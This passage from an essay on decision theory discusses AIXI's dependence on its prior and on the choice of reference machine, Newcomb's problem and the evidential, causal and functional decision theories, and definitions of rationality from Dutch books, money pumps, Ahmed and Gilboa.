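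While the agent follows P, the trap and the ordinary prior predict the same things, so no observation can change the trap's probability. It stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99% when ε = 0.01. If the agent departs from P, it has about a 99% chance of getting nothing and about a 1% chance of, at best, a perfect future. Departing is therefore worth less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If following P is worth more than 0.01, the agent correctly maximises its expected reward by following P.

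A dogmatic AIXI can do worse than random guessing. Suppose it earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and P gets only every third digit right. The agent then averages ⅓ per digit, while random guessing would average ½. Given several slot machines, it can spend its whole life on any one that pays something. Only an agent that cares solely about the next reward is immune, because threats about the future don't affect its choices.

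Leike and Hutter also describe an *indifference prior* for agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps. It comes from a machine that reads the first m digits of each program as a code for scrambling the agent's actions. All the codes have equal weight, so the agent should expect the same results whatever it does. Every policy is then optimal, and what the agent does depends on how it breaks ties.

These priors cause trouble for the measurement of intelligence as well. Legg and Hutter had proposed in 2007 to define an agent's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is

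Υ(P) = Σ w(e) × V(P, e)

where V(P, e) is the reward that policy P can expect in environment e, w(e) is the weight of e under a universal prior, and the sum runs over all computable environments. AIXI gets the highest possible score, provided that it and the examiner use the same machine. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior built around a very bad policy, an examiner with an ordinary prior will give it a score as close to the minimum as one likes.

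The fault can instead lie in the examiner's prior. An examiner who knows AIXI's first action can define an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other. If the examiner gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI will score at most 0.001, and any policy that starts differently will score at least 0.999. Similarly, every computable policy, even "do nothing", gets almost the highest possible score under some universal prior. A score on this measure is meaningless without a specified reference machine, just as the trader's expected takings are meaningless without a value for p. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though one that may still serve as a gold standard.

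### Do simplicity priors agree?

Defenders of universal priors have their own theorem that, for any two universal machines, the complexity of any object on one machine exceeds its complexity on the other by at most a constant number of bits. This constant is the length of a translator that lets one machine run programs written for the other, so it does not depend on the object being described.

This is a strong reply for pure prediction. Someone who uses a universal prior to predict a sequence of binary digits produced by a computer program will make a limited number of mistakes, and the limit is proportional to the complexity of the sequence. Changing the machine raises the limit by at most a constant. A constant number of extra mistakes doesn't matter over an infinite sequence, but it might over a human lifetime. If a machine has no programs shorter than m digits, as in the indifference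 prior, the agent isn't guaranteed to make fewer than m mistakes, and may have no more than m predictions to make.

The reply fails for an agent that acts. No theorem limits the damage to AIXI from a change of machine, and the dogmatic prior shows why none can. Requiring machines to have short translators to and from some ordinary reference machine would not exclude this prior. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run everything the ordinary machine runs. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the policy P, but that description is short for a policy such as "do nothing". The requirement also depends on the choice of the ordinary reference machine.

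One could fairly object that nobody would build a dogmatic machine except to prove a theorem, and Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural. But "natural" is hard to define. In 2010 Müller tried to derive a definition from the machines themselves. He made the probability that one machine simulates another depend on the length of the translator between them, and looked for a stable distribution over all machines. He found that none exists. Preferring natural machines may be sensible, but at present it is another judgement that the user of the theory has to make.

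### Does evidence remove the difference?

The most common reply to worries about priors is that evidence eventually outweighs them. Suppose the trader starts as if she had already seen 2 warm days and 8 cold ones, so her p is 0.2, while her neighbour starts as if he had seen 8 warm and 2 cold, so his is 0.8. She loads soup and he loads ice cream. Over the next hundred days, 60 are warm. Adding these to their starting counts gives her p = 62/110, or 0.56, and him 68/110, or 0.62. They still disagree slightly, but both values are well above the threshold of 0.4, so both load ice cream.

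This worked because each of them gave some probability to the truth at the start, they had time to watch a hundred days, and they could see the weather whatever they had in the van. The last condition doesn't hold for agents in general, whose choices can affect what they observe. Suppose there is a second market across the river, and the trader believes that its regulars never buy from strangers. She stays away, so she never finds out whether they do. Her neighbour, who believes the opposite, goes there once and finds out that morning, but the two could still disagree after living side by side for forty years.

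The dogmatic prior is an extreme version of the trader's belief about the second market. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI's estimate of what its own policy will earn converges to the truth under any prior, but that it may never learn what other policies would have earned. Under a dogmatic prior, the agent never tests its beliefs about those other policies.

This does not happen in every environment. If every situation can recur, so that no mistake is permanent, and the agent looks further and further ahead over time, then the best policy under its prior comes to do as well as the best policy for someone who knew the environment from the start. In other environments, the agent can be made to explore more than is optimal under its prior. Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero in the long run, whichever universal machine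 it uses.

This guarantee seems to provide a standard for learning agents that does not depend on the prior, but it compares the agent at each moment only with the best it could do from its current situation. An agent that has by mistake entered a situation with tiny rewards and no way out meets the standard perfectly, because it can do no better from there. BayesExp must also take exploratory actions to which it assigns a high probability of being extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter list this as the only optimality notion they examined that is nontrivial, achievable and independent of the choice of machine, but they doubt that it is a good one.

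## Newcomb's problem and what losing shows

Two people can have the same goals and probabilities and still disagree about what it is rational to do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. An agent has two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take just the opaque box or take both. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted her choice. If he expected her to take just the opaque box, he put the million in it. Otherwise he left it empty. She knows all this and wants only money.

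| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Two kinds of expected utility

The trader loading her van could use a single formula for expected utility because her choice was no evidence about the weather. A choice in Newcomb's problem is strong evidence of what the opaque box contains, and theorists disagree about whether that matters.

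*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news about the results. It weights each outcome by the probability of the state given the action:

V(action) = Σ P(state | action) × U(outcome of the action in that state)

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

*Causal decision theory* recommends the action expected to cause the best results. It treats the states as facts the agent can no longer affect, so she uses the same probability for each state whichever action she is considering. Let q be her probability that the million is in the box. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 whatever q is.

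Both sides have the arithmetic right. Causal theorists agree that people who take one box average $990,000, and evidential theorists agree that the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

Dominance seems to favour taking both, since that row of the table is better in each column. But one can describe the same problem with different states:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
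|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither action dominates. Dominance reasoning is sound only if the states are independent of the actions. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the split between the two theories to the kind of independence they require. Evidential theorists require the states to be probabilistically independent of the actions, as they are in the second table, where the predictor is right 99% of the time whatever she does. Causal theorists instead require causal independence, which the first table has because nothing she does now can change yesterday's prediction.

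With these sums of money, evidential decision theory favours taking only one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is barely better than chance.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who take one box usually end up rich, and they have long taunted those who take both for being poor. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, takes a careful version of the taunt from the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price:

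1. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box do better on average than people who take both.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Therefore taking one box foreseeably does better.
4. Therefore causal decision theory commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. Their first two premises are hard to deny, so the dispute is about whether doing better on average makes a choice rational. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that one cannot simply assume that rational choices maximise the average return, because that average is the evidential expected value, which causal theorists reject as a guide. He thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation. In that form, the argument is that followers of evidential decision theory are richer, and that the best explanation is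 that they choose better.

Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, offered a different explanation on behalf of those who take both boxes: "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million." The opaque box was already empty when they chose, and they took all the money available. Lewis argued that they were poor because the predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people.

Newcomb's problem is the clearest case in decision theory of someone excusing a loss as unavoidable, and whether the excuse works depends on what "available" means. The two-boxer could have taken only the opaque box, but it was empty, so she would not have found a million in it. Lewis's reply requires that a result count as available only if some action open to her would produce it, given what the box actually contains. An evidential theorist can call a result available if some action open to her would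 make it reasonable to expect that result, and taking one box would make it reasonable to expect a million.

The definitions of failure that fitted the courier do not clearly classify the two-boxer's poverty. Taking one box would not have filled her box, so her poverty was not avoidable. But it does not clearly count as unavoidable either, because 99 out of 100 people who take one box become millionaires, so taking one box looks like a choice she could have relied on. Excusing her requires reading "relied on" causally as well.

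Whether a causal theorist could have avoided the loss also depends on when you ask. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) discusses a version by the philosopher James Joyce in which a psychologist offers you $1,000 on a Monday. The previous Friday, he deposited a million dollars in your bank account if he expected you to refuse. By Monday, refusing can only cost you $1,000. But on the Thursday before the prediction, a causal theorist would have an excellent causal reason to turn herself into someone who refuses, if she could.

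Lewis did not expect his reply to persuade his opponents. He asked whether they should at least admit that a good enough predictor could make rational people poor, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined the predictor announcing that he will now leave a million only for people he expects to violate evidential decision theory. Suppose the violation is taking one box. Then anyone who takes one box can expect a million, so the theory recommends taking one box, and doing so does not violate it. The same reasoning applies if the violation is taking both. If the theory is indifferent, neither choice violates it, so the predictor never leaves a million. But then taking both is better by $1,000, so the theory is not indifferent. The announcement therefore contradicts itself. This means that followers of evidential decision theory can never be sure, when they choose, that the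 predictor has richly rewarded the choice they think irrational. They can also consistently deny that causal theorists face a predictor who rewards irrationality. Lewis called the result a standoff.

### Equal opportunities

Wells compares Newcomb's problem with one in which an observer puts the million in the box if the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and gets a million. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and gets $1,000. Blue is much richer, but only because of her eyes, and she throws away $1,000 a month by leaving the other box. Wells argues that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem works from a brain scan, people who take one box are rich because their brains have the feature he rewards.

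This explains Lewis's reply well, but an evidential theorist can resist the comparison. Blue knows her eye colour before she chooses, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, and evidential decision theory would have her take both. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is evidence about the box. Comparing two agents is fair only if their circumstances are alike apart from their choices and whatever those choices make a difference to. If "makes a difference to" means "causes", the contents of the box are part of the circumstances, and comparing the agents' incomes is unfair. If it means "is evidence for", the contents are among the things the choice makes a difference to, and the comparison is fair. One therefore has to settle the original dispute before judging the argument from riches.

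Wells tries to escape this deadlock with a case in which a fair coin distributes the opportunities. If the coin lands heads, a box contains a cheque for $6,000, and if it lands tails, an invoice for $4,000. The agent can pay $3,000 for the box or take it free. Paying is obviously foolish. A predictor, whom we can assume is always right, has predicted whether she will pay for the box, and has set a light based on his prediction and the box's contents. The light is on if the box has the cheque and he expects her to take the box free. It is off if the box has the invoice and he expects her to pay for the box. In the other two cases, he tosses another coin to set the light. She can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

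After she has looked, the evidential expected values are these:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on and she pays, he must have expected her to pay. If he had expected that and the box held an invoice, the light would be off, so the box must hold the cheque, and she gains $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is only two in three. The same reasoning favours paying when the light is off. So a follower of evidential decision theory knows that if she looks, she will pay for the box whatever she sees. Before looking, she would rather take it for free, so she pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light.

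She loses $1,000 a round on average. A follower of causal decision theory looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000. The coin gives both of them the cheque equally often, so Wells attributes the difference in wealth to their choices.

One objection is that the evidential agent does worse only because she cannot bind herself to take the box free after looking. Wells answers that the causal agent cannot bind herself either and still does better, so that inability does not explain the gap. Ahmed, as Weatherson reports, replies instead that comparing the two agents is unfair because at the first stage they expect different things of their later selves, and so are not in the same situation. Weatherson objects that the agents' expectations also differ in Newcomb's original problem, where a causal theorist expects an empty box and an evidential theorist a full one. If different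 expectations about one's own choice make comparisons unfair, the argument from riches fails in the case that inspired it. His answer seems good against anyone who uses the argument against causal decision theory, but it does not support using the argument against evidential decision theory.

### Wealth created and wealth held

A causal theorist may want to keep some connection between rationality and money without counting the money the predictor hands out. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow develops one in a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe eventually proposes to measure what people do with the wealth in front of them. An action's loss is what the alternative would have brought on average, in the cases you expect to face when you choose that action, minus what the action brings on average. If the predictor is 99% accurate, Chloe takes all of the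 $11,000 her boxes hold on average, while Erica leaves behind $1,000 of the $991,000 hers hold on average.

Sometimes every choice wastes something. In another game there are two doors, and the predictor leaves $100 behind the one he expects you not to open. If he is right 80% of the time, whichever door you choose makes you $20 on average and the other would have made you $80, so you waste $60. Chloe does not count this as irrational, because squandering is "a sin for which you can be forgiven, if the squandering is unavoidable." She condemns only people who squander more than they had to.

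Chloe's rule separates avoidable loss from unavoidable loss precisely, but it can require people to make choices that leave them poorer. Suppose envelope Y always contains $20, and envelope X contains $100 if a 90% reliable predictor expected you to take Y, and nothing otherwise. People who take X get $10 on average when they could have had $20 from Y, so they squander $10. People who take Y get $20 when they could have had $90 on average from X, so they squander $70. Chloe's rule requires taking X because that squanders less, even though people who take Y end up with twice as much.

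Chloe accepts this. She compares the predictor's money to an inheritance, which doesn't make the person who receives it a wise investor. Erica thinks she deserves credit for her millions because leaving the $1,000 behind is evidence that the millions are there. By the end of the dialogue, Chloe and Erica have a new measure of success but still disagree about Newcomb's problem.

### A score that depends on an irrelevant number

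Weatherson's own example suggests that average wealth is a poor test even when it favours the causal side. A coin lands, and a player called Chooser sees it and says "Up" or "Down". A demon who has not seen the coin then guesses how it landed. The demon has already predicted, almost perfectly, what Chooser would say after heads and what she would say after tails, and uses that prediction to interpret what she says. If her answer tells the demon nothing, or surprises it, it guesses at random. Chooser's payoffs are these:

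| Coin | Chooser says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should say "Up", but the theories differ about tails. If the demon expects "Up" after tails as well, the answer tells it nothing about the coin, and Chooser can expect 34 for "Up" and 22 for "Down". If it expects "Down" after tails, it will take "Up" as a sign of heads, and Chooser gets 40 for "Up" and 44 for "Down". A follower of evidential decision theory assumes the prediction is right, so she compares 34 for "Up" with 44 for "Down" and says "Down". She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's causal theory adds each answer's payoffs under the two predictions, which gives 74 for "Up" and 66 for "Down", and says "Up". Someone who always says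 "Up" gives the demon no information about the coin and averages 127.

If the 400 is replaced with any positive number x, neither player changes what she says, because x matters only after heads, where they agree. But the follower of Gallow's theory then averages (108 + x)/4, which exceeds 42 only if x is above 60. So the score depends on a number that is irrelevant to the only choice on which they differ. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists cannot coherently use the argument from riches, and he suspects the same is true of every theory that judges a choice only by what can still follow from it. He leaves open whether theories that also look back to earlier stages may use it.

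### Testing theories instead of actions

Greene thinks success should come first and that people debating the problem have usually tested the wrong thing. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who varies the treatment, controls for everything else and observes the effect. In Newcomb's problem, we can vary either the agent's action or the decision theory the agent uses. If we vary the action and hold the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always adds $1,000. If we vary the theory before the prediction is made, the prediction varies with it, and people whose theory recommends one box tend to get the million. The theory's effect on the payoff is also causal, so Greene thinks even someone who cares only about causes can favour taking one box.

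His approach does not always support evidential decision theory. In a *transparent* version of the problem, the agent can see inside both boxes before choosing. Followers of evidential and causal decision theory then take both boxes whatever they see, so the predictor usually leaves the second box empty. Someone who would take only the second box, even after seeing inside both, usually finds a million in it. In another case, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself does no harm. Neither a person's choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion, so Greene's test favours smoking if she enjoys it.

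Greene also considers a test fair only if agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and if their theory affects their rewards only through the choices it leads them to make. A billionaire who pays people simply for being evidential decision theorists is therefore not running a fair test. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor rewards anyone he expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. This undermines Lewis's description of the predictor as rewarding irrationality.

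But Greene still needs an argument for testing theories instead of actions. He argues that bad luck, false beliefs and limited abilities can keep people from their goals, but that it would be odd if their rationality did. Many people will find this attractive, but Lewis could agree that it is odd and blame the predictor.

### Why success gives no neutral score

The three measures of success give different winners because each holds something different constant:

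| What the comparison holds constant | Opaque box | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of the boxes | Both, by $1,000 | Both, by $1,000 |
| Only what the agent knows when she chooses | One, by $979,000 | Both, by $1,000 |
| Everything except her theory and its effects | One, by $979,000 | One, by $979,000 |

A causal theorist uses the measure in the first row, an evidential theorist the second and Greene the third. Each theory scores highest on its own measure, so choosing a measure is about as hard as choosing a theory. An experiment cannot settle the choice, since all three agree about how much money everybody would have in each case.

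Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a recipe for constructing a problem case against any decision theory. One could take this to show that no theory wins on every reasonable test, because each does worse than some rival in some case. One response is to deny that the rivals faced equivalent problems. But Skalse notes that a definition of equivalence strong enough to block the recipe also affects how we compare theories in Newcomb's problem.

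Some philosophers test decision theories by whether their verdicts seem right. Kment argues in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory, that some of Ahmed's examples support evidential decision theory, and that we need a new account to get all the cases right. This method avoids choosing a measure of success, but it relies on intuitions about cases, and people who take one box in Newcomb's problem have different intuitions about it from people who take both.

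### Functional decision theory

Greene describes what a successful theory should achieve, and *functional decision theory* is an attempt to achieve it with a single rule. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) have the agent ask which output of her decision function, the procedure that turns a problem into a choice, would lead to the best outcome. Other things can depend on the same function. If you predict that a calculator will show 76 when someone enters 34 + 42, your prediction and the display agree because both depend on addition, though neither causes the other. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) uses this example to explain *subjunctive dependence*, and holds that Newcomb's predictor and the agent both depend on her decision procedure in the same way.

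The agent should therefore imagine the prediction changing along with her choice. When the box is opaque, she calculates the same expected values as an evidential theorist, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she takes one. When the boxes are transparent, she still takes only one, even when she can see the million and the extra $1,000. In the smoking lesion case she smokes, because the lesion does not depend on her decision procedure.

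The rule is hard to make precise. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that a predictor need not model anybody's procedure. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor might only ask where people come from. Functional decision theory would then apparently recommend taking both, although the usual reasons for taking one seem just as strong. MacAskill also doubts that there are facts about which procedure a physical object is running. Suppose a foreign calculator puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when ours does not. It computes something different from ours if the sign means "negative" there too, but the same thing in another notation if the sign means "positive", and nothing inside the calculator determines which meaning the sign has.

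Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, also objects that the theory requires agents to reason from mathematical falsehoods. To consider the option she rejects, an agent has to suppose that a function gives an output it does not give, which is like supposing that 34 + 42 is 77. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, and the theory's supporters acknowledge that they have no full account of how to reason from one.

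Schwarz also disputes the claim that people who follow functional decision theory do better. Suppose a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1, and you will never face a similar situation again. The theory recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people they expect to refuse. Schwarz thinks refusing is insane once the threat has arrived. Among people who face the threat, those who pay do far better, though those who would refuse may do better if we also count how often people are threatened. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

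### The Bomb

In MacAskill's strongest case against the theory, you choose between two open boxes, Left and Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death if you take it. A predictor who died long ago put a bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and nothing if she predicted that you would take Left. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice will not affect anyone else or any later prediction.

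Functional decision theory recommends taking Left. If dying is as bad for you as losing D dollars, a policy of taking Left costs D × 10⁻²⁴ dollars on average, because the bomb is there only when the predictor errs. A policy of taking Right always costs $100, so Left is the better policy unless D is more than 10²⁶. But you can see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It requires an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of every payoff to choose whatever gives her most.

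Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, replied that one should judge the choice by its expected utility under the prior for the whole decision problem. MacAskill objects that if your prior favoured avocado sandwiches but you have since learned that you prefer hummus, you should apparently still choose avocado by this standard. A commenter under the essay convincingly replies that the prior is used to evaluate policies, and "take whichever you turn out to like" is a better policy than "always take avocado". In most problems, following the best policy under the prior means using what you learn in the ordinary way. The Bomb is different because what you would do on seeing the bomb affects whether it is there.

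According to the same reply, a decision problem should always specify how agents predictably get into it, and agents should be judged on everything that process can produce, including the vast majority of cases in which someone who takes Left finds no bomb. MacAskill can say that this answers a different question. He distinguishes a standard for right actions from a procedure that is good to follow, and would apply causal decision theory to both. He can then agree that a disposition to take Left is good to have before the prediction, and still call taking Left now a mistake.

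Another commenter points out that the case does not specify what the predictor's simulation of you saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would take Left, so your bomb must be an error. Taking Right when you see a bomb then costs you nothing in the usual case, so a policy-based theory can recommend it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) rules out this response by specifying that the predictor considered exactly what you would do on seeing the bomb.

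With that clarification, a defender of functional decision theory has to treat your death as an accident, the one bad result in a trillion trillion from an excellent policy. The courier had the same excuse when the bridge closed by chance, but he had no sign that he should take the ring road that morning, whereas you can see the bomb and can walk away for $100. Your death is an avoidable failure if we judge the rationality of your action now, and bad luck if we judge that of the policy. The definitions of luck and avoidable failure do not determine which we should judge.

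## Rationality as the absence of avoidable failure

Theorists who cannot agree on a prior or a measure of success can still try to agree on what a rational agent never does. Under the negative definition of rationality, an agent is irrational only if she avoidably fails to achieve her own ends. This definition is less demanding than an absolute standard. It also seems to rely only on what the agent herself supplies, though that depends on what "avoidable" means.

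### Losing whatever happens

The simplest form of the definition rules out dominated actions. The trader would take such an action if she loaded ice cream on a day when she cared only about the rent. The definition is more powerful when applied to several choices together, each of which looks harmless on its own.

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together lose money in every state. Suppose the trader gives a probability of 0.6 to a warm day tomorrow and also 0.6 to a cold one. She will think 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the day is warm, and for another that pays £1 if it is cold. If she buys both, she spends £1.20 and collects £1, so she loses 20p whatever the weather. If her probabilities were 0.45 each, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 90p, and she would pay out £1. She avoids both losses only if her two probabilities add up to 1.

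Any pair that adds up to 1 is acceptable, so the argument, like Savage's axioms, does not determine her prior. It also assumes that someone who would buy either ticket by itself will buy both. She could instead stop after the first, and would then have made only an ordinary bet on the weather.

A *money pump* exploits preferences instead of probabilities. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, imagines someone choosing among three apartments with the same rent:

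| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | a garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | a brick wall | 30 minutes |

She prefers B to A because the extra space and the lovely view outweigh the commute. She prefers C to B because it is bigger and closer to work. But she prefers A to C because the garden and the very short commute outweigh the lack of space. Each preference makes sense, yet together they form a cycle. A rental agency lets her choose between A and B, and she takes B. It then lets her exchange B for C, and she does. Finally, it offers her A in exchange for C and a $25 fee, which she thinks is worth paying. She now has apartment A and $25 less than if she had taken A at the start. Ten rounds would cost her $250.

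One might expect her to stop trading once she sees where it leads. In *Rational choice*, Ahmed works through a pump, devised by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, that catches people who plan ahead. Alice has A, and she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, by enough that a few cents make no difference. On each of three mornings she may pay 1¢ to swap A for C, C for B, or B for A, depending on what she holds. What she ends up with depends only on how many times she swaps:

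| Number of swaps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's final holding | A | C, less 1¢ | B, less 2¢ | A, less 3¢ |

She prefers each of these to the one on its left. So on Wednesday she will swap whatever she holds. On Tuesday she knows this, so she is choosing between one more swap and two, and she prefers two. On Monday she can work out that she will make three swaps in all if she swaps now and two if she refuses, and she prefers three. So she swaps every morning, knowing what is coming, and ends up paying 3¢ for the thing she had at the start.

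### Ahmed's stability definition

Money pumps trouble only people who mind losing money. Ahmed offers a definition that applies whatever the agent cares about. It uses her *choice function*, written C, which picks out from any set of options those she would be prepared to take. She faces decision trees, in which one choice leads to another until she reaches an outcome, and nothing depends on chance. For a tree T,

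- T* is the set of all the outcomes at the ends of its branches,
- C(T*) is the set of outcomes she would be prepared to take if she could pick directly from all of them, and
- C*(T) is the set of outcomes she might reach by following C from one choice to the next.

A choice function C is rational if and only if, for every decision tree T over the possible outcomes,

C*(T) ⊆ C(T*)

Wherever her choices take her, then, she must end up with something she would have accepted at the outset.

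Suppose a diner chooses at random between two restaurants. Restaurant A serves egg, ham and tuna sandwiches. Restaurant B serves ham sandwiches, tuna sandwiches and salad. She orders ham if salad is on the menu and tuna if it is not. She therefore gets tuna at A and ham at B, so C*(T) = {ham, tuna}. If she chose directly from all four dishes, she would take only ham or salad, so C(T*) = {ham, salad}. Tuna is in the first set but not the second, which makes her choice function irrational.

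Ahmed's other example is a guest at a party who, when choosing between two amounts of wine, always takes the larger. But if she could choose from none, one or two glasses, she would choose one. The host offers her a glass, and if she accepts it he will offer a second. If she refuses the first glass she gets none, and if she accepts it she goes on to take two, so her own choices prevent her from getting the one glass she wanted. If the host offered beforehand to hold her to a single glass, she would have good reason to agree, although this would give her no outcome that wasn't already available. Ahmed proves that anyone who is irrational in this sense, and who looks ahead in a way he defines, will sometimes prefer to have her options restricted.

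Neither the diner nor the guest can blame ignorance or the outside world. The diner knows both menus, no dish runs out, and the result depends entirely on what she does. She hasn't slipped either, because she did exactly what she was disposed to do. She also fails by her own standard, since she would have rejected tuna if she had seen all the dishes on one menu. Ahmed thinks this gives "irrational" its force. Someone can use a particular tree to show her that she is defeating her own purposes. If no such tree exists, she can always answer that she ends up with something that satisfies her.

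Surprisingly, the definition still allows cyclic preferences. Suppose somebody chooses fruit like this:

| Menu | What she would take |
|---|---|
| Apple, banana | Apple |
| Banana, cherry | Banana |
| Cherry, apple | Cherry |
| All three | Apple or banana |

If she must first choose between smaller menus that together contain all three fruits, at least one menu has a banana on it. From any menu with a banana, she takes either the banana or an apple. She would have accepted either from the full bowl, so she can always choose a menu that leads to something acceptable. She may finish with an apple when she could have had a cherry, which she prefers to an apple when those are the only two options. Ahmed does not count that as a failure, because she does not want a cherry when all three are available.

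The cycle would be irrational if an apple were the only fruit in the full bowl that would satisfy her. If she is offered one bag with an apple and a cherry and another with a banana and a cherry, she takes the cherry from the first and the banana from the second, so she cannot get an apple.

Alice can escape her pump in the same way. Suppose that, out of the four possible holdings, she would be content with any except "A, less 3¢". She can avoid that one by refusing to swap on Monday, because then she cannot make three swaps. She reaches this choice by considering all four holdings together, rather than comparing two at a time as in the earlier reasoning. Ahmed argues that nobody could persuade her to go back to comparing them in pairs, since that leads to the only result she wants to avoid.

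The definition is stricter when chance is involved. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone gets a drink or a fixed prize. With a scarf as the prize, she would choose in advance to have tea if she wins the drink, but with an umbrella as the prize, she would choose coffee. Once she has won the drink, she can no longer get the prize, so she faces the same choice between tea and coffee in both games. If she would then take tea, she fails in the umbrella game, and if she would take coffee, she fails in the scarf game. The definition therefore requires something close to Savage's sure-thing principle. Ahmed himself finds it odd that the definition requires this but not the more obvious principle that preferences be transitive.

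### Gilboa's test

Ahmed takes from Gilboa the idea that irrational people are those whom one could talk out of their choices. For Gilboa, a way of behaving is irrational for a person if she feels embarrassed by it after someone takes her through an analysis of what she did. The analysis must not use facts she lacked at the time or reasoning too complex or imaginative for her to have carried out.

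Gilboa illustrates these limits with chess. If the rules guarantee that every game ends, logic alone determines whether White can force a win, Black can, or each can force at least a draw. Nobody knows which, because there is no practicable way to calculate it, and most players feel no shame about that. People do feel shame about *framing effects*, in which they choose differently when the same options are described in different words. He has shown many classes of students that they did this, and none of them defended their choices. The test thus excuses bad luck, because it ignores new facts, and failures that were beyond the person's powers of calculation.

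A reader commenting on a Jotwell review of Gilboa's work objected that the test counts stubborn people as more rational than thoughtful ones. A commenter who appears to be Gilboa concedes in reply that this notion of rationality is odd, and says that its purpose is to help decision theorists talk to the people they advise.

Gilboa had raised a similar difficulty himself. *Questions in Decision Theory* (Gilboa, 2010) describes two people who answer the questions of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people's answers are inconsistent with maximising expected utility. When a theorist explains the independence axiom to them, one understands it and wants to change her answers, while the other doesn't understand it at all. On Gilboa's test, the first person was irrational and the second was rational.

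He accepts this because he wants the test to serve a practical purpose, which is to decide whether to teach people a theory or change it. Teaching makes sense if people want to change their choices once they understand the theory. If they shrug and think the theorists are "crazy mathematicians", they will keep behaving the same way, and the theory should change. That is a good reason to record how people react, but it hardly shows that the man who did not understand the argument was rational. One could count only the reactions of people who understand the argument, but somebody would then have to decide what counts as understanding. Theorists who are sure of an axiom may conclude that anyone who rejects it has not understood it.

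Ahmed's definition avoids the problem because it depends on a person's choices and not on her reaction to criticism, so the diner is irrational even if she refuses to listen. But his definition also has a loophole. Someone who would be content with anything on any menu always satisfies it, because for her C(T*) contains every outcome. She can never fail because she is indifferent, much as the stubborn person passes Gilboa's test by refusing to reconsider.

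### Do people want to change their choices?

Gilboa called for experiments to find out which axioms people want to obey. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had already run one in 1974. They gave people explicit arguments for the axioms, and many kept violating them. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) report in *Reconsidering mistakes* that Humphrey and Kruse obtained the same result for the independence axiom in 2024, using Savage's own arguments. For decades, most researchers took such persistence to show that the violations were deliberate.

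Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, challenged that view with an experiment in three stages, using lotteries with prizes of up to $30:

1. Subjects said which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The rules included six standard axioms, which the experimenters explained with coloured circles instead of formulas. A subject who selected a rule might have it make a choice for her that counted for real money. If she chose lottery A over B and B over C, for example, the transitivity rule would give her A over C.
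2. They chose between lotteries, in questions that made violations likely.
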